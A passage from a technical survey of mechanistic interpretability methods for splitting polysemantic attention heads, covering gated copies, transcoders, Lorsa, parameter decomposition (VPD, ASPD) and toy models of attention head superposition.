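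One could narrow the replacement layer by training perhaps eight new heads on the output of one original head, using the same error and penalty. This removes much of the engineering difficulty. If simple rules can label the original head's behaviours, it also provides the numerical measure that Jermyn and colleagues lacked. For the line-width head, one could measure how much of the output comes from a single new head, separately for years, words and line breaks.

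The new heads need different initial weights, because eight identical copies of the original head would receive identical gradients and never separate. Adding noise would make the copies differ, but in toy-model experiments on gated blocks, starting from random weights resolved superposition more reliably. Noisy copies might still help when splitting a head, because the original head's QK circuit already attends to the right tokens and the new heads would not have to relearn this.

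The number of heads left in use would be an estimate of the number of behaviours. This estimate is credible only if it stays the same when one starts with 16 heads instead of eight, or changes $\lambda$ moderately.

Gates offer a different route for a single head. The researchers who proposed them suggested freezing copies of the original weights and training only the gates, which they thought might reduce polysemanticity while preserving what the head does. If the gates of the $n$ copies sum to one for every pair of positions, then

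$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}\sum_{j\le i} g^{m}_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j \;=\; \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

This split is exact on every input. All tokens still compete in the original softmax, so the split preserves rules such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". The theorem that rules out exact splits into separate attention patterns doesn't apply, because it concerns ordinary heads without gates. In the line-width head, a gate that lets three-digit endings attend to "1" would also keep the cutoff at 1986, since it can only pass on attention already present in the original head.

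But the L0.6 penalty does not cause a single head to split. A polysemantic head already does all its jobs alone, so one copy with its gate always open, and the others always closed, matches the output perfectly with the lowest possible penalty. In the toy models, no single head could follow all the conflicting rules, so the block had to use several to reduce the error.

Something else therefore has to separate the behaviours. The researchers suggested penalising the gates along other dimensions, such as positions instead of heads, but did not try it. A more direct method would be to use labelled examples to train each gate to open on one behaviour's pairs and close on the others, with an extra gate for anything unlabelled.

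Another limitation of gated copies is that each one still contains the full original QK circuit. The gates show which pairs belong to which behaviour, but not which part of the circuit produces the attention. To find that part, one could train ordinary heads to reproduce the gated outputs, using the nuclear-norm penalty to keep each head simple. The remaining error would measure how much of the original computation depends on the behaviours sharing a softmax.

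## Replacing a layer with many one-direction units

Another way to automate the search for behaviours is to make each new unit much simpler than a head. The three methods that do this restrict each unit to writing in one direction. At each position, the unit computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the output. The units far outnumber the original heads, but only a few are active at any one position.

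Luger and colleagues point out that this could separate behaviours that a head writes in different directions. The imaginary head for brackets and surnames, for example, would need two units. The methods differ mainly in where they get their attention patterns:

| Method | What it reads | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The heads' averaged values | The original ones, already applied |
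| Multi-token transcoder | The residual stream | A mixture of the original ones, fixed for each unit |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | The residual stream | New ones, each shared by a group of units |

### Autoencoders on the attention output

An attention-output autoencoder starts after the heads have finished attending. Kissane and colleagues joined the averaged values of all the heads at position $i$ into one long vector $r_i$ and trained an autoencoder to rebuild it:

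$$r_i \approx b + \sum_f a_f(r_i)\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of unit $f$, $a_f(r_i)$ is its nonnegative activation, and $b$ is a constant. A penalty during training keeps most activations at zero.

In the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the average number of active units per position ranged from 3 to 21. When Kissane and colleagues put the rebuilt vectors back into the model, the vectors preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, where 0% is the result of removing the layer's output. The researchers sampled 30 units per layer and could interpret about 80% of them.

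An autoencoder cannot explain why a head attended to a particular token, because it never sees the queries and keys. It can show which tokens a unit's activation came from. With the attention pattern held fixed, the activation (before negative values become zero) is a sum with one term for each head $h$ and earlier position $j$, plus a constant:

$$A^h_{ij}\; w_f^h \cdot W_V^h x_j$$

where $w_f^h$ is the part of the unit's input weights that reads head $h$.

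### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues wanted units that describe both what information moves and where it moves. Their multi-token transcoder works in three steps:

1. At every position $j$, an encoder reads the residual stream and computes an activation $a_f(x_j)$ for each unit.

2. Each unit has a list of numbers $\ell_{f,h}$, its head loadings, which set how much it uses each original head's attention pattern. The unit moves its activations to later positions using this mixture of patterns.

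3. At the receiving position, the unit multiplies the total by its output direction $d_f$.

The rebuilt output of the layer is therefore

$$\hat{o}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \ell_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

In transcoders with 100,000 units trained on an 18-layer model, many units had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of mostly 1s. Others attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single softmax head can do this because its attention weights are never negative, so these units could not be turned directly into new heads.

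Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn jointly what information moves and where it moves. They trained an ordinary autoencoder, then gave each of its features its own attention head, keeping the features fixed while training the heads. The resulting units were much harder to interpret than those of a transcoder that learned both jointly. They often attended broadly or mixed several functions, and at most levels of sparsity they matched the layer's output no better than the transcoder did, or substantially worse. An autoencoder's features alone are therefore a doubtful list of behaviours, since a behaviour includes where the head attends.

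### How Lorsa works

Neither of these methods learns new attention patterns. Lorsa does, and He and colleagues designed it as a full substitute for an attention layer. It reads the same input as the original layer and works as follows:

1. It has several QK circuits, each of which computes an attention pattern $A^g$ in the usual way, with a softmax.

2. Each unit $m$ belongs to a group $g$ that shares one of these patterns. The unit reads one number from every earlier position and averages these numbers using the pattern:

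$$z_i^m = \sum_{j \le i} A^{g}_{ij}\,\big(w_V^m \cdot x_j\big)$$

3. At each position, Lorsa keeps the $K$ units with the largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

4. It multiplies each remaining activation by the unit's output direction $w_O^m$ and adds up the results.

Training minimises the mean squared error between this sum and the original layer's output. The selection in step 3 replaces a penalty on active units. A unit outside the top $K$ writes nothing, so, like a gated head, it needs no attention sink.

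| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa's QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa's units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active units per position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million, 18 million | 64 million, 512 million |

He et al. would have preferred to give each unit its own simple QK circuit. They tried smaller QK circuits while holding the total number of parameters fixed, and the match became much worse once the circuits were smaller than an original head's. Fewer units shared each circuit in these versions, so sharing cannot explain the worse match. Attention units may need many QK dimensions, or small circuits may just be harder to train.

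In Pythia-160M, 64 units share each QK circuit, and the original heads also have 64 output directions. A group is therefore almost identical to an ordinary head, except that Lorsa switches the group's output directions on and off separately. He and colleagues found that units in a group often have related but distinct functions, and that in some groups the units have no clear connection. If each group had one job instead, Lorsa would already be a wide layer of monosemantic heads.

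### How closely Lorsa matches the layer

He et al. compared Lorsa with autoencoders of the same size on Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit from examples, then used the description to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. For each of the 12 layers, one test covered when the unit was active and another covered which earlier tokens contributed. Lorsa scored higher in six of the 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Its units are therefore about as easy to describe as autoencoder features.

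Lorsa's reconstruction is less accurate. It left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK weights started from random values. The unexplained share was 11.2% when they started from the original heads' QK weights, and 12.4% when those weights were also frozen. He et al. take the higher error with frozen weights as evidence that Lorsa learns something the original QK weights don't contain. But the difference is only about one percentage point, so most of Lorsa's accuracy does not depend on new attention patterns.

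Lorsa generally had a larger error than the autoencoders, as expected, because an autoencoder receives the vector it has to rebuild. The two methods tended to have large errors in the same layers and on the same tokens, and their errors pointed in related directions. He et al. suggest that both may miss very rare features, or parts of the computation that are nonlinear or active almost everywhere. An error of this kind in a split head could hide a rare behaviour.

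Most of Lorsa's units were also inactive, as were most units in the attention autoencoders. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, traced this to the low effective rank of attention outputs. Effective rank counts directions but gives less weight to those with little variation. It was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Units that start in random directions therefore point partly along directions in which the layer's output hardly varies.

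Their remedy is to start every unit inside the part of the space that the layer uses. Together with a change of optimiser, this cut the share of inactive units from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with a million units. The same kind of start also helped Lorsa. The remedy matters even more when these methods are applied to a single head. A head in Llama-3.1-8B writes to at most 128 of 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction has on average only 3% of its squared length in the space the head can reach. Training on the head's averaged value vector, which has only 128 dimensions, can also avoid the problem.

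Later versions of Lorsa are easier to use. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a guide from the Fudan University team behind the method, strongly recommends starting from the original attention weights. According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, in February 2026 the team introduced complete replacement models, which use Lorsa for attention layers and transcoders for MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each Lorsa unit, it lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the attention. These pairs partly explain why a unit attends where it does, but each unit still writes in one direction.

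### One behaviour, hundreds of units

The main objection to these three methods is that they divide broad behaviours, such as copying and succession, among many units. Luger and colleagues argue that each of these may be better understood as a single behaviour, even though it needs many output directions.

Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of units that each perform induction for one token. A unit for "board", for example, is active on the second "black" when "blackboard" has appeared earlier. In a million tokens, they found only 68 cases where this pattern occurred and the unit was inactive, and in those cases "board" was clearly not the right prediction. Lorsa has similar units for "you", for last names and for Italian text. It also has three units in one layer of Pythia-160M all labeled "abbreviations in parentheses".

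The pressure to keep few units active helps explain this. Suppose a head copies 1,000 different words using 50 output directions. A hundred units, one for each direction and its opposite, could represent every word, but a typical word would need many of them at once. With 1,000 units, one for each word, only one needs to be active at a time. A method that rewards sparsity will favour the second solution if it has enough units. The number of units it uses then reflects how many different words the head copies and how many units are available, so it is a poor measure of how many jobs the head has.

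The small units can still be informative. On the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found that three Lorsa units in Llama-3.1-8B carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. A single "copy the number" head would hide this detail about how the model represents numbers.

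For splitting a head, though, units for individual words are a poor substitute for a general rule such as copying. A head that copies will also copy a rare name that was absent from its training data, but units for common words will miss that name unless some combination of them happens to represent it.

In the line-width head, these methods could probably isolate years with one or two units. Line breaks would probably need more, and long words might need one unit for each common word piece. The result could separate all three behaviours but contain hundreds of units, and someone would have to work out which units belong to the same behaviour.

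### Putting the units back together

Jermyn and colleagues tried to recover larger units from their transcoders by grouping units with similar head loadings. Units with the same loadings use the same attention pattern and differ only in what they move, so a group of them might be one attentional feature with several output directions. Induction units formed tight clusters, often with nearly identical loadings. Other clusters seemed to track the current position in a sentence, predict delimiters or perform induction in code.

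Jermyn and colleagues tested whether behaviours came in distinct types using k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, $k$. Distinct types would be expected to produce many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Cluster sizes followed a smooth power law as $k$ varied over many orders of magnitude, with many small clusters, fewer large ones and no gap between them. They repeated the analysis with autoencoders trained on the value vectors of two layers, in case the limit of one layer had blurred the clusters, with similar results.

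The clusters therefore give no natural number of heads, since one can ask for 20 clusters or 200. Behaviours may form a continuum, with some induction features moving a lot of information and others only a little. Alternatively, there may be boundaries that head loadings are too crude a measure to reveal.

Head loadings don't help split a single head. A transcoder trained on one head has only one attention pattern to mix, so every unit gets the same pattern, apart from a constant factor. A researcher would have to group the units by something else, such as the kinds of tokens the head attends from and to.

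### Describing the units by rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, developed a method that could supply this information. They trained a separate autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and tried to describe each unit with explicit rules about the head's input. They looked for three kinds:

- A skip-gram rule makes a unit active when one feature occurs earlier and another occurs now. One unit, for example, is active on "then" after an earlier "If".

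- An absence rule suppresses a unit when some other feature occurs earlier. One unit is active at the end of web addresses, but less so if "twitter" appears in the text.

- A counting rule depends on how often a feature occurs. One unit tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

To find the first kind, they used two scores. For a unit that reads the head's output along direction $u$, a query feature $f_q$ and a key feature $f_k$, these are

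$$\text{attention score} = f_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_k, \qquad \text{value score} = u^{\top} W_V f_k$$

If both scores are high, the head attends from $f_q$ to $f_k$, which activates the unit. For each unit, the method shortlists 100 key features and 100 query features. It then ranks the 10,000 possible pairs by their scores or by how strongly each pair affects the unit on sample text.

Friedman and colleagues tested the rules by using them to predict whether a unit was active. A majority of the units could each be described well with about 100 skip-gram rules, but the results were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 passages that activated a unit most with passages where the unit was inactive, leaving out weak activations. A hundred rules is also a long description, and may sometimes be another list of examples of one broad behaviour.

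The absence rules are evidence that real heads use competition among keys. In the web address example, "twitter" draws attention away from the "://" that would activate the unit. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of such a distracting token to the start of a text, the unit's activation fell further with each copy. The paper's figures for the share of units with a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority, based on a rough check of each unit's top-scoring pair. In ordinary text, the distractor appeared in 5% to 25% of the cases where the skip-gram pattern occurred. A split that puts the distractor and the original target in different heads can lose this suppression.

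Rules like these could turn one-direction units into full heads. A researcher could train an autoencoder on one head and extract rules for each of its units. Units whose rules involve similar queries and keys would go into one group, $G_m$. The group's combined output,

$$t_i^{(m)} = \sum_{f \in G_m} a_f(r_i)\, W_O\, d_f$$

could then replace the hand-labelled training target for new head $m$. With a separate target for what the autoencoder missed, the targets would add up to the original output. Nobody appears to have tried this. Luger and colleagues recommend applying the existing methods to a few early-layer heads that people already understand, and the line-width head would show whether hundreds of units fall back into three groups.

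## Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders, Lorsa and wider layers of heads all learn new weights, which may produce a head's output through a different computation from the original model's. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into simple pieces that add up to the originals. The same architecture could run with any combination of these pieces as its weights, so the pieces cannot rely on a kind of computation that the model lacks.

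A matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices in countless ways. Parameter decomposition looks for a sum in which as few pieces as possible matter on any given text. The first such method was impractical because each piece had as many numbers as the whole network and researchers had to guess how many pieces would be active at once. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices and trained a function to predict which pieces matter. They tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they knew. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach to a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on a task that requires an induction head, and to GPT-2 Small on two sentences about athletes.

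Bushnaq and colleagues then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and used it to decompose all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a complete language model. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of dimension 128.

### How VPD chooses its pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each rank-one piece, or subcomponent, reads along one direction $v_c$ and writes along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces miss, so the sum is exact by definition, and a term in the loss keeps $\Delta$ small. Training works as follows:

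1. A second network reads the model's activations and gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there. A value of 0 means that one could remove some or all of it without changing the model's predictions. The remainder always has importance 0.

2. Each piece is multiplied by a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1.

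3. The model runs with these masked weights, and training reduces the difference between its predictions and the original ones. Some masks are random. Others come from an adversarial search, which adjusts the masks to make the predictions as bad as possible.

4. A minimality penalty, the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all pieces and positions, pushes the importances towards zero.

5. A further penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a piece is important, so one piece used on 2% of tokens costs more than two pieces used on 1% each.

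The last penalty is there because a rank-one piece can still perform two computations. If both write in the same direction $u$, their sum $u v_1^{\top} + u v_2^{\top} = u (v_1 + v_2)^{\top}$ is also rank-one. The penalty doesn't always work. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input points along $v_c$ or in the opposite direction.

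### Why the pieces don't multiply

Methods that reward sparsity tend to split a broad behaviour, such as copying, across hundreds of narrow units. VPD also rewards sparsity, but the masks in steps 2 and 3 penalise this splitting.

Suppose a matrix copies every vector in a plane unchanged, and the training text contains only three such vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. Two pieces are enough to copy anything in the plane, but most inputs need both. With three specialised pieces, $aa^{\top}$, $bb^{\top}$ and $cc^{\top}$, each input needs only one. On input $a$, the first piece alone gives exactly $a$. But if the other two are unimportant there, the output should stay the same whether or not they are present. Adding the second piece gives $a - \tfrac12 b$, which points in the wrong direction, and adding both gives $1.5a$, which is too long. These errors show up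 under masking, so the specialised pieces lose their advantage.

This helps explain why the number of live pieces (those active at least once in a million tokens) stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity eightfold. Sparsity and accuracy barely changed, so the extra capacity went unused. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their units whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. However, VPD's stable number is a count of rank-one pieces, not of behaviours.

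The decomposition is less accurate than the exact sum suggests. Removing only the remainder raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the pieces that have some importance at each position, about 205 on average across the whole model, raises it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The importances are also unreliable under a long adversarial search. The predictions remain reasonably accurate after 20 steps, but after 320 steps the damage is more than half of what setting every decomposed matrix to zero would cause. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because a long enough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that normally do nothing, but they expect that a better version could withstand much more.

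### A score as a sum over pairs

The pieces of the query and key matrices also divide the attention scores. Each query piece reads one direction of the residual stream for the whole layer, but writes a separate slice $u^h_{Q,c}$ into the query of each head $h$. Key pieces work the same way. Leaving out the remainders, the score of head $h$ is

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{c,\,c'} \big(v_{Q,c}\cdot x_i\big)\,\Big[(u^h_{Q,c})^{\top} R(j-i)\, u^h_{K,c'}\Big]\,\big(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_j\big)$$

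Each term corresponds to one query piece and one key piece. The first factor measures how strongly the reading token activates the query piece, and the last measures how strongly the earlier token activates the key piece. The factor in square brackets depends only on the weights, the head and the distance between the tokens, which enters through $R(j-i)$, the rotation from rotary position encoding.

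Plotting the middle factor against distance therefore shows at what range a pair affects attention. Only the usual sign of each piece's activation can't be read from the weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues took it from sample text. The sum keeps every cross term, including negative ones that stop a head from attending somewhere. The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues have a similar form, but they pair features of the residual stream rather than parts of the head's own weights.

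### The attention pieces of one layer

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at layer 1, the second of the four layers. Few of its query and key pieces are live, which here means an average importance above one in a million:

| Matrix | Live pieces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 15 | q:308, linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" |
| Key | 48 | k:290, newlines and end-of-text markers |
| Value | 226 | v:42, "and", "or", "but" and "&" |
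| Output | 97 | o:983, titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

Fifteen query pieces and 48 key pieces form 720 pairs, which account for nearly all of where six heads attend. The layer uses about five times as many pieces to determine what the heads write.

Researchers would usually call L1H1, head 1 in this layer, a previous-token head. On average it puts about 60% of its attention on the token before the current one and the rest elsewhere. The score terms separate two behaviours.

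The first comes from query piece q:316 and key piece k:329. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively, so the pair depends little on what the tokens are. It raises attention scores at short distances and has a weak or negative effect at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference to the average attention patterns.

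The second behaviour uses q:316 again, but with k:119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences, and its effect is strongest at longer distances. In L1H1, though, it seems mainly to make boundary tokens attend to themselves, while head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back.

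Because q:316 takes part in both behaviours, ablating it cannot show that they are separate. Bushnaq and colleagues got better evidence by removing only the term for q:316 and k:329 from the scores, which eliminated attention to recent tokens on the prompts they examined. For the boundary pair, they relied on the weights and on attention patterns in individual prompts, and did not similarly test whether the model's predictions depend on it.

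A third behaviour is more selective. Query piece q:308 is strongly active on most linking verbs, but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "she is", one can remove it without consequence, because no key piece responds to "she" in a way that matches it. Two key pieces do match it:

- k:218 responds to "it".

- k:485 responds most strongly to "there", and also to "here" and "it".

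Together these pairs detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", mostly in head 3 and less so in head 5. The detector is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two pairs probably aren't separate behaviours. The same four value pieces tend to be important alongside either key piece, and only one other value piece goes with k:485 alone, so the head writes much the same information in both cases.

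### From pieces to separate heads

VPD divides any one head's weights exactly, because the head's slices of all the pieces, plus the remainder, sum to its original weights. A researcher could then assign the terms of the attention score to new heads. For L1H1, one new head would get the term for q:316 and k:329, and another the term for q:316 and k:119. Both would need a copy of q:316, but each term would appear only once, so the new heads' scores would still sum to the original score.

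The attention patterns would not, because all the terms in a head share one softmax. This makes L1H1 a hard case. Almost every token activates q:316 and can therefore trigger both behaviours, so the query does not indicate when a new head should stay inactive. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that competition between pairs already affects what the heads do. Some heads attend only to nearby boundaries, perhaps because other terms outweigh the boundary term further away. Without those other terms, a separate head could attend much further back than the original does.

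Researchers would also have to work out which value and output pieces go with each pair. For k:119 alone, Bushnaq and colleagues list 17 closely associated value pieces. Their automatic grouping method only uses pieces that are important at the same position, which is a serious limitation for attention because the query piece acts at the reading token and the key piece at an earlier one. A method that puts every piece in exactly one group also has no good place for q:316.

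In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal note from the AI company Goodfire, Mayner compared ten measures for deciding which pieces belong together. In toy models with known mechanisms, grouping pieces that tend to be important together scored 0.99 at recovering the correct groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best measure based on gradients scored 0.25. Mayner found that grouping by shared importance also preserved predictions better than the alternatives in the 67-million-parameter model. But the toy models were built from MLP layers, so their results don't show whether the measure can match queries with keys.

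Every query and key piece in layer 1 also has some weight in more than one head. Even q:308, one of the more concentrated pieces, has substantial weight in two. Taking one head's slice of such a piece reproduces that head faithfully, but it may isolate only part of the behaviour.

VPD might be most useful for the earlier steps of a split. The pairs provide a list of candidate behaviours that no one has to think of in advance, and the score terms indicate which behaviour is responsible when one token attends to another. These labels could supply a separate training target for each new head, replacing the handwritten rules otherwise needed to define those targets. No one appears to have tried this.

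Decomposing only the head of interest, on text where its behaviours occur, would take less compute, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model on a subset of its data might work. However, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* warns that when a decomposition needs only a small part of the original model, training can use the unused parts to build new computations. The resulting decomposition may be simpler than the original mechanism, but it no longer explains how that mechanism works.

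### Pieces tied to features

VPD judges each piece by its effect on the model's final predictions. In a deep model, many layers separate a weight matrix from those predictions, which makes the training signal less direct. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed a method that trains on the output of the matrix itself. It is called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), and it works as follows:

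1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each position and computes a sparse set of features, much like a sparse autoencoder.

2. Each feature controls one rank-one piece of the weight matrix. The piece is on when its feature is active and off otherwise.

3. Training reduces two errors at once: the error in rebuilding the residual stream from the features, and the error in rebuilding the matrix's output from the pieces that are on.

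Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four passages that activated a piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% for ASPD and 22% for VPD. On an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it was 62% for ASPD and 20% for VPD. VPD did better on GPT-2 Small, at 37%, and reached 53% when they ignored positions where a piece had low importance. This filter hardly helped on the larger models. They ran VPD on single matrices with their own settings, so a better-tuned version might do better, but nobody has yet shown that VPD works well beyond small models.

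They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and examined the heads that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had established what these heads do on this task. Cao and colleagues looked for the query and key pieces behind each one:

| Head | Role in this sentence | Main query piece | Main key piece |
|---|---|---|---|
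| 3.0 | Attends from the second "John" to the first | "John" | "John" |
| 4.11 | Attends from "went" to "John" just before it | Tokens after a name | Names |
| 5.5 | Attends from the second "John" to "went" (induction) | Names | Tokens after a name |
| 8.6 | Attends from "to" to the second "John", so that later heads avoid that name | Prepositions | Names and pronouns, especially repeated ones |
| 9.6 | Attends from "to" to "Mary" | Prepositions and verbs linked to a person | Names |

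Removing the main pieces from the weights weakened the expected attention in every case, and in head 5.5 it eliminated the induction pattern. The pieces don't fully explain the mechanism, though. A key piece for any token after a name matches both "and", which follows "Mary", and "went", which follows "John", so it doesn't by itself explain why head 5.5 attends to "went". Cao and colleagues found no piece for "the token after John" and think that using more pieces might reveal one.

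ASPD makes it easier to match key pieces with value pieces. The query, key and value matrices of a layer share an encoder, so a key piece and a value piece with the same number are active on the same tokens. In head 4.11, for example, key piece 341 and value piece 341 both respond to names, which connects what the head attends to with what it copies. The query piece still has to be matched separately.

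The method doesn't require two properties that matter for splitting. Its pieces don't have to sum to the original weights, so new heads built from them would start with an error, and the pieces don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues omitted both requirements because they made a closely related method worse on most measures, but they agree that the second helps prevent narrow, redundant pieces. They found many pieces for "tokens after a name", only a few of which mattered, and suspect that some are fragments of one broader piece. Researchers also set the number of pieces in advance (6,144 per matrix in GPT-2 Small, with 32 active on average), so that number doesn't show how many behaviours a head has.

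The study of GPT-2 Small traces one role per head on a single sentence, so it doesn't test whether the pieces can separate unrelated roles. Head 1.4 of attn-only-4l would be a better test for both methods. Researchers already know of three behaviours of that head that affect the model's predictions, and the model has only four layers, as does the model that VPD has decomposed.

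## When a behaviour is shared with other heads

Every method for splitting a single head uses that head's output as its target. This assumes that the head does each of its jobs alone. Suppose instead that two heads share a behaviour, so that later layers use the sum

$$b_i = t_i^{(1)} + t_i^{(2)}$$

A perfect split of head 1 isolates $t_i^{(1)}$, but the match to head 1 does not show that $t_i^{(2)}$ exists. This matters little if each head does the same thing at half strength, but it matters more if the heads correct each other. For example, head 1 might write $b_i + e_i$ while head 2 writes $-e_i$. An exact split of head 1 then has to preserve $e_i$, and anyone studying the new heads would look for a purpose for $e_i$ that they could not understand without looking at head 2.

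### Toy models and their corrections

When Anthropic found clashing skip-trigrams spread over several heads in May 2023, the researchers did not yet know what algorithm the heads were using.

In July 2023, Anthropic reported that two heads are enough to follow a large number of these rules without error. Take the rules "0 earlier, 1 now, so predict 4" and "0 earlier, 2 now, so predict 5". A copying head always attends to the current token and raises the prediction that would be right if 0 had appeared. A negative copying head attends to 0 if it can, and otherwise to the current token:

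| Text | Copying head | Negative copying head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 earlier, 1 now | Raises 4 | Attends to 0, writes nothing | Raises 4 |
| No 0, 1 now | Raises 4 | Attends to 1, lowers 4 | Nothing |

There can be more rules than heads because the rules were the wrong thing to count. Trained models don't separate the two roles this cleanly, and each head implements a subset of the rules. Even so, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

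Splitting the negative copying head alone would give two heads. One would attend to 0 and write nothing, so it would look like an attention sink. The other would lower the probability of 4 after 1 and of 5 after 2. Their sum could match the original head exactly, but nobody could tell that the purpose is to check for 0 without also looking at the copying head.

The correction also affects how to read *Gated Attention Blocks*, which trained wider layers on the same kind of clashing rules until each rule had its own head. This is a valid way to divide the work among heads, but it doesn't show that the original model had one unit per rule.

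Two other researchers then built a model in which heads share work for a different reason: the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each text contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, among irrelevant tokens. At the end, the model must say which of the ten possible pairs appeared. In the two-head model they describe, each head attends to whichever signal token ranks highest in its own order of preference:

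- Head 0 prefers 2, then 3, then 4, then 1.

- Head 1 prefers 1, then 4, then 3, then 2.

If the text contains 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 had 2 been present, so it raises only the pairs that contain 3 and not 2, namely (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4). Head 1 attends to 4 and raises (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Only (3,4) is raised by both heads. A split of head 0 could reproduce its output perfectly, but most of the pieces would each support several answers rather than just one.

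A critic pointed out that one head can do this task if its dimension is at least 4. The head attends equally to all the signal tokens and, for each one, adds 2 points to every pair that contains it once and 3 to the pair that contains it twice. If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, the pair (3,4) gets 4 points, (3,3) and (4,4) get 3, and the rest get at most 2. The researchers had already noticed that one head could be enough. One of them later agreed that sharing and interference are not enough to count as superposition, but noted that two heads of dimension 1 can also solve the task, which is less trivial. Their larger heads shared the work even though one could have done it all, so the fact that a single head could perform a behaviour is poor evidence that it does so alone.

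The model that Anthropic described in January 2024 is closer to superposition in other parts of a network. It starts with five "true" attentional features, each with its own attention pattern $A^k$ and OV matrix $W^k$, and trains two heads to imitate their combined output after a ReLU. Each feature $k$ has a pair of mixing weights, $m_k = (m_{k,1}, m_{k,2})$, that determine how much of it goes into each head. The same weights mix the patterns and the OV matrices, so the two heads together apply

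$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_k m_{k,h}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_l m_{l,h}\,W^l\Big) \;=\; \sum_{k,l}\,(m_k\cdot m_l)\,A^k_{ij}\,W^l$$

Reproducing all five exactly would generally require $m_k \cdot m_l$ to be 1 when $k = l$ and 0 otherwise. Five vectors in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some features must interfere. The trained vectors formed a pattern much like those in earlier toy models of superposition, where features often form regular polyhedra. This tended to happen only when the OV matrices were sparse, probably because interference then does less damage.

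Splitting one head on its own fails badly when it shares a behaviour with other heads. Head 1 contains 25 terms of the form $m_{k,1}\,m_{l,1}\,A^k_{ij}\,W^l$, and 20 of them pair one feature's attention with another feature's information. Head 2 offsets some of this interference, but an exact split of head 1 has to reproduce all of it.

However, this model is given its attention patterns and only learns to mix them, while a real head has to produce its pattern with a softmax. Luger and colleagues, some of whom worked on these models, say it isn't clear that any of the toy models capture something that happens in real heads.

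### What real models show

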